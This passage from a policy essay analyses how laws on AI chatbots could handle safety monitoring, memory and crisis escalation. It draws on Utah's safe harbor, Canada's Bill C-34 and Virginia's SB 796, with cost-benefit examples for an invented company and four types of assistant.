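A safe harbor instead makes it less risky for a company to look. Utah adopted a limited one for mental health chatbots in 2025. A company that writes a detailed safety policy, follows it and files it with the state's consumer protection division gains a defense against accusations of practicing without a license, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. It must also keep records of how it developed the chatbot, including the models and training data it used and how it collects and shares users' data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

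According to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, the defense applies to licensing claims under two subsections of state law. It would not help a company sued by a victim's family for failing to warn. Utah also lets companies keep their policies from the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its own policy.

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes requiring companies to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on when to escalate threats of violence. They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the authorities after human review, and use their own judgment about content that is worrying but not clearly illegal. They would have no general duty to monitor.

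This would improve on the present arrangement. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out that OpenAI wrote its own threshold with minimal outside oversight. But the proposed threshold resembles the one OpenAI used in June 2025, when it decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Without a duty to monitor, a company could also publish an excellent escalation policy but never detect the cases it covers.

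Some people who worry about privacy support safe harbors. Wrigley and Hanson, who criticized laws requiring "evidence-based" suicide detection, want clearer safe harbors for companies trying to balance safety with privacy. Canada's Bill C-34 would let companies defend themselves by showing due diligence, according to Mondaq. The strength of that defense will depend on what the new regulator considers diligent.

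### The invented company under four rules

In the earlier example, monitoring costs the company $5 million a year plus $10 million in damages, and prevents 30 harms of $1 million each. A safe harbor would remove the damages. Liability for unreasonable omission would make a company that doesn't monitor pay for the 30 harms.

| Rule | Cost of monitoring | Cost of not monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
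| Liability only for known dangers | $15 million | $0 | Not monitoring |
| Safe harbor alone | $5 million | $0 | Not monitoring |
| Liability for preventable harms | $15 million | $30 million | Monitoring |
| Safe harbor and liability together | $5 million | $30 million | Monitoring |

A safe harbor alone makes monitoring much cheaper, but monitoring still costs the company more than doing nothing. Liability alone is enough to make the company monitor, because monitoring then saves it $15 million. Adding the safe harbor still helps, because it raises the company's saving to $25 million, which equals society's gain from monitoring.

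The difference matters when monitoring is expensive. If it cost $25 million, society would still gain $5 million from it. A company facing liability alone would pay $35 million if it monitored and $30 million if it didn't, so it wouldn't monitor. With the safe harbor, it would pay $25 million if it monitored, so it would.

The combination also survives weak enforcement. Many victims will never sue, and others won't be able to prove that monitoring would have saved them. Let p be the share of the 30 preventable harms that the company expects to pay for. It will monitor if

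- under liability alone, 30p > 15, so p must be more than one half
- with the safe harbor as well, 30p > 5, so p must be more than one sixth

Damages should cover only the harms that monitoring would have prevented. If a company that didn't monitor had to pay for all 100 harms, it would be willing to spend almost $100 million on monitoring to qualify for the safe harbor, even though the monitoring would prevent only $30 million of harm.

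### When monitoring isn't worth it

None of these sums counts the users who are in no danger. The imperfect detector described earlier raises 9,999 false alarms a year. Suppose each does $1,000 of harm, and the average user would pay $10 a year not to be monitored:

$30 million − $5 million − $10 million − $10 million = a gain of $5 million

If users valued their privacy at $20 a year, society would instead lose $5 million from monitoring. The company would pay the same in both cases, so a rule that made it pay for every preventable harm would push it to monitor even when monitoring did more harm than good.

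Courts could prevent this by penalizing only unreasonable omissions and by counting lost privacy and false alarms as burdens, as Learned Hand's test allows. But nobody knows what users' privacy is worth to them, and a company that can't predict the verdict has a reason to monitor just in case. If a safe harbor is available, monitoring is cheaper whenever the chance of having to pay the $30 million is above one in six. So the feature that makes the combined rule work under weak enforcement can also lead companies to monitor people when they probably shouldn't.

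Letting less intrusive designs qualify for the safe harbor would reduce the damage. Suppose detection on the user's device costs the company $3 million and prevents 20 harms. Its warnings appear only on the user's screen, so false alarms and lost privacy do almost no harm, and society gains about $17 million. Society gains only $5 million from monitoring on the company's servers when users value their privacy at $10. If both designs qualify, the company will choose on-device detection because it is cheaper. If only server monitoring qualifies, the company will choose that, because on-device detection would leave it liable for the ten harms that design doesn't prevent.

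A safe harbor also shouldn't excuse reckless reporting. A company that is liable for missed dangers but not for false alarms will make its detector too sensitive. Critics see a similar risk in C-34. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that platforms will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The Epoch Times article on the bill raises the same concern about chatbots, whose makers would face unclear obligations and heavy penalties.

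The bill would at least produce some evidence. According to its text on the Parliament of Canada website, it would require companies to tell the regulator how many times they notified the police, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The regulator could compare those reports with what the police found.

### Basic protections for every assistant

Lawmakers can also impose some duties regardless of an assistant's features. A model bill from the American privacy group EPIC (2026) covers all chatbots and protects all users, including adults. JCOTS likewise concludes that there is no meaningful distinction between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for company.

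Two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study define the systems they cover differently. HB 635 largely copies New York's definition, including the condition about retained information. SB 796 covers any open-ended chatbot that keeps track of a conversation over several turns. Nearly every assistant does that, so removing persistent memory wouldn't exempt a company from SB 796.

Basic protections are also the easiest to verify, because an inspector can pose as a user in crisis and check the response. Companies that wanted to avoid them would have to look for exceptions. SB 796 applies only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users, which would leave out many small companion apps. In California, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after changes that industry had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

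The think tank ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) calls most proposals of this kind overly restrictive, with vague definitions of harm and a reliance on age checks that at the very least inconvenience adults. A duty to respond to a crisis needs no age check, so it avoids part of this objection. Miers and Yeh raise an objection that is harder to answer, that pushing a hotline at the first mention of distress makes some people feel ashamed or more hopeless. A law could account for this by letting the assistant keep talking while it offers help, whereas C-34 would require it to interrupt.

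Any protection that suits every assistant will be modest. A crisis message doesn't help the woman with the blood thinner, or a man whose delusions grow a little each week. But demanding more of every assistant soon becomes intrusive. SB 796 would require companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user shows signs of a mental health crisis, so some false alarms would bring responders to people's homes. It would also require companies to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent, which usually means observing them over weeks. JCOTS suggests that children's accounts keep no data between chats by default, which would make it hard for a company to notice a child's growing dependence.

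SB 796 also contains a rule that depends on what a company knows. A company would have to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to its chatbot, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Unless lawmakers add a duty to look for these incidents, as the European Union did for high-risk systems, a company could reduce its reporting by not finding out about them.

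### Putting the reasons on record

Lange's independent reviewers would examine why a company chose not to monitor. Legislators have proposed milder versions of this review. C-34 would require a company to produce a "digital safety plan", yearly or at another regular interval, that assesses its chatbot's risks, describes its safeguards and how well they work, and lists the staff and money devoted to them. JCOTS suggests filing risk assessments with Virginia's behavioral health department. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that regulation address companies' internal policy choices and that outside researchers have a way to test chatbots.

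A safety plan describes what a company does, so it might never mention a feature that the company left out. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, has said he is open to reasonable amendments, and a short one could fix this. It could require each company to address a standard list of features, such as memory across chats, human review of flags and emergency contacts, and explain why it left any out. This would also make companies consider features they had never thought of.

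Companies' explanations for omitting memory or sensing would often be worthless, since lawyers would write them and most would cite privacy. Companies could more usefully report figures for what their tests detected with and without the feature and what it would cost, along with the less intrusive designs they tried. Regulators could check the figures without guessing at motives, and courts could use them to decide whether an omission was reasonable.

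However, mandatory disclosure can discourage research. C-34 would make companies summarize any research they conduct into harmful behavior by their chatbots or risky design features, and publish most of it. As Matthews and Postlewaite showed for product testing, a firm that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. The required risk assessment limits this effect, but a company could probably satisfy it with a few vague pages.

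Outside checks have limits too. Accredited researchers could ask for access to the data behind a Canadian safety plan, but not for the conversations themselves. Excluding the conversations protects users but also prevents researchers from finding dangers that the company's software missed. Virginia's problem is more basic because, as JCOTS acknowledges, no state agency there has the technical expertise to oversee such a law.

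### Telling users what the assistant will miss

Disclosure to users doesn't reduce their privacy, and it leaves companies free to design what they like. C-34 would require public guidelines describing how a chatbot handles crises. A law could easily require companies to also disclose what the assistant forgets, whether anyone reviews conversations, and which dangers the assistant doesn't look for.

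Customers might then reward safer products. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that America's five-star crash ratings made safety a selling point for cars, and that the same could happen with chatbots. In the invented example, monitoring would pay for itself if it brought in $1.25 per user per month, or about 42 cents with a safe harbor.

Statements about memory are fairly easy to check, because an inspector could repeat the deletion test that Jarin and colleagues ran. The Federal Trade Commission has already asked companies how they keep and delete users' information and how they support their claims about what their chatbots can do, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026).

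MacCarthy's objection to disclaimers applies here. A carmaker can't sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail and simply tell drivers not to rely on them. A notice that an assistant may miss a suicidal message likewise moves the risk to someone badly placed to manage it. The notice also doesn't protect a stranger whom a user plans to attack, because the stranger never sees it.

Notices work best when somebody might be about to rely on the missing feature, such as when the woman asks which painkiller to buy. She would probably never read the same fact in the terms of service. A company can explain what kinds of violent threats it looks for and who reads them without publishing the exact signals that would help dangerous users avoid detection.

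### Four assistants

The best combination of penalizing, accepting and requiring the omission depends on what people use the assistant for. Someone can use ChatGPT to look up facts, confide a personal problem and ask about medication in one afternoon, so the law would have to base duties on what an assistant is doing as well as on how its maker describes it.

Suppose a search tool forgets each session when it ends, and persistent memory would prevent one $1 million harm a year among its million users. That benefit is worth $1 a year per user, and many people would pay more than that to keep their searches private, so lawmakers should permit the omission. They should still require careful answers, a response to crises within the session and a clear notice that the tool forgets.

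Forcing such a tool to keep records would invite the criticism that Canada's separate bill on police access to data has attracted. That bill would require companies to retain more metadata, meaning information about communications other than their content. In The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026), Matt Hatfield of the civil society group OpenMedia says no democracy should make basic services keep a "filing cabinet" on millions of people suspected of no crime. Stored conversations would reveal far more than metadata.

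Companion apps are different because users return to them regularly and confide in them. An app that stores a woman's birthday to keep her talking can also store the fact that she talked about suicide on Monday. The law could require any companion with persistent memory to keep brief safety notes for a limited time, and forbid it to use a person's despair to prolong conversations. For children, this would mean adding a safety exception to New York's ban on using what they said in earlier sessions.

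Tying the duty to memory would ordinarily encourage companies to drop memory, but the incentive is weak here because memory is much of what customers pay for and safety notes cost little by comparison. To test compliance, an inspector could mention suicidal thoughts in three separate chats and see whether the assistant's response changed. The law should also cover small apps that pose a significant risk, as C-34 could.

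The case for requiring memory is strongest for a medication assistant. People use it to keep track of their pills and check whether drugs are safe together, which it can't do reliably without a current list of what they take. A company that left the list out to avoid a duty to warn would be selling a defective product, and MacCarthy's comparison with a human professional gives courts a sensible standard. The requirement should cover medicines and allergies but not unrelated personal information, such as what a user says about their marriage. The list could stay on the user's phone or in the records of the hospital that provides the assistant. If the user refuses to store a list, the assistant should ask about other medicines each time.

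A company might try to avoid the requirement by calling its product a general wellness guide. The law could prevent this by covering any assistant that offers to manage a user's medicines. The woman with the blood thinner used a general-purpose assistant that made no such offer, so a duty to ask would have been enough to protect her.

A home device with a microphone calls for the most restraint, because it can hear guests and children who never agreed to its terms. The law should forbid the company to keep recordings of ordinary household sound, and should not require constant listening for danger. It should let people choose fall detection that runs on the device. Even a good detector that raised only one false alarm per home per year would produce about 2,700 a day across a million homes. The device should therefore ask whether the person is all right before it calls anyone, and call a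 chosen relative before an ambulance unless the danger is obvious.

Lawmakers could state that a safety check doesn't count as companionship, so that makers don't leave it out to keep California's exemption for impersonal speakers. Makers should also have to say plainly, on the box and during setup, whether the device can call for help. Otherwise, an old man who lives alone may assume that a device that can hear him shout will get help.
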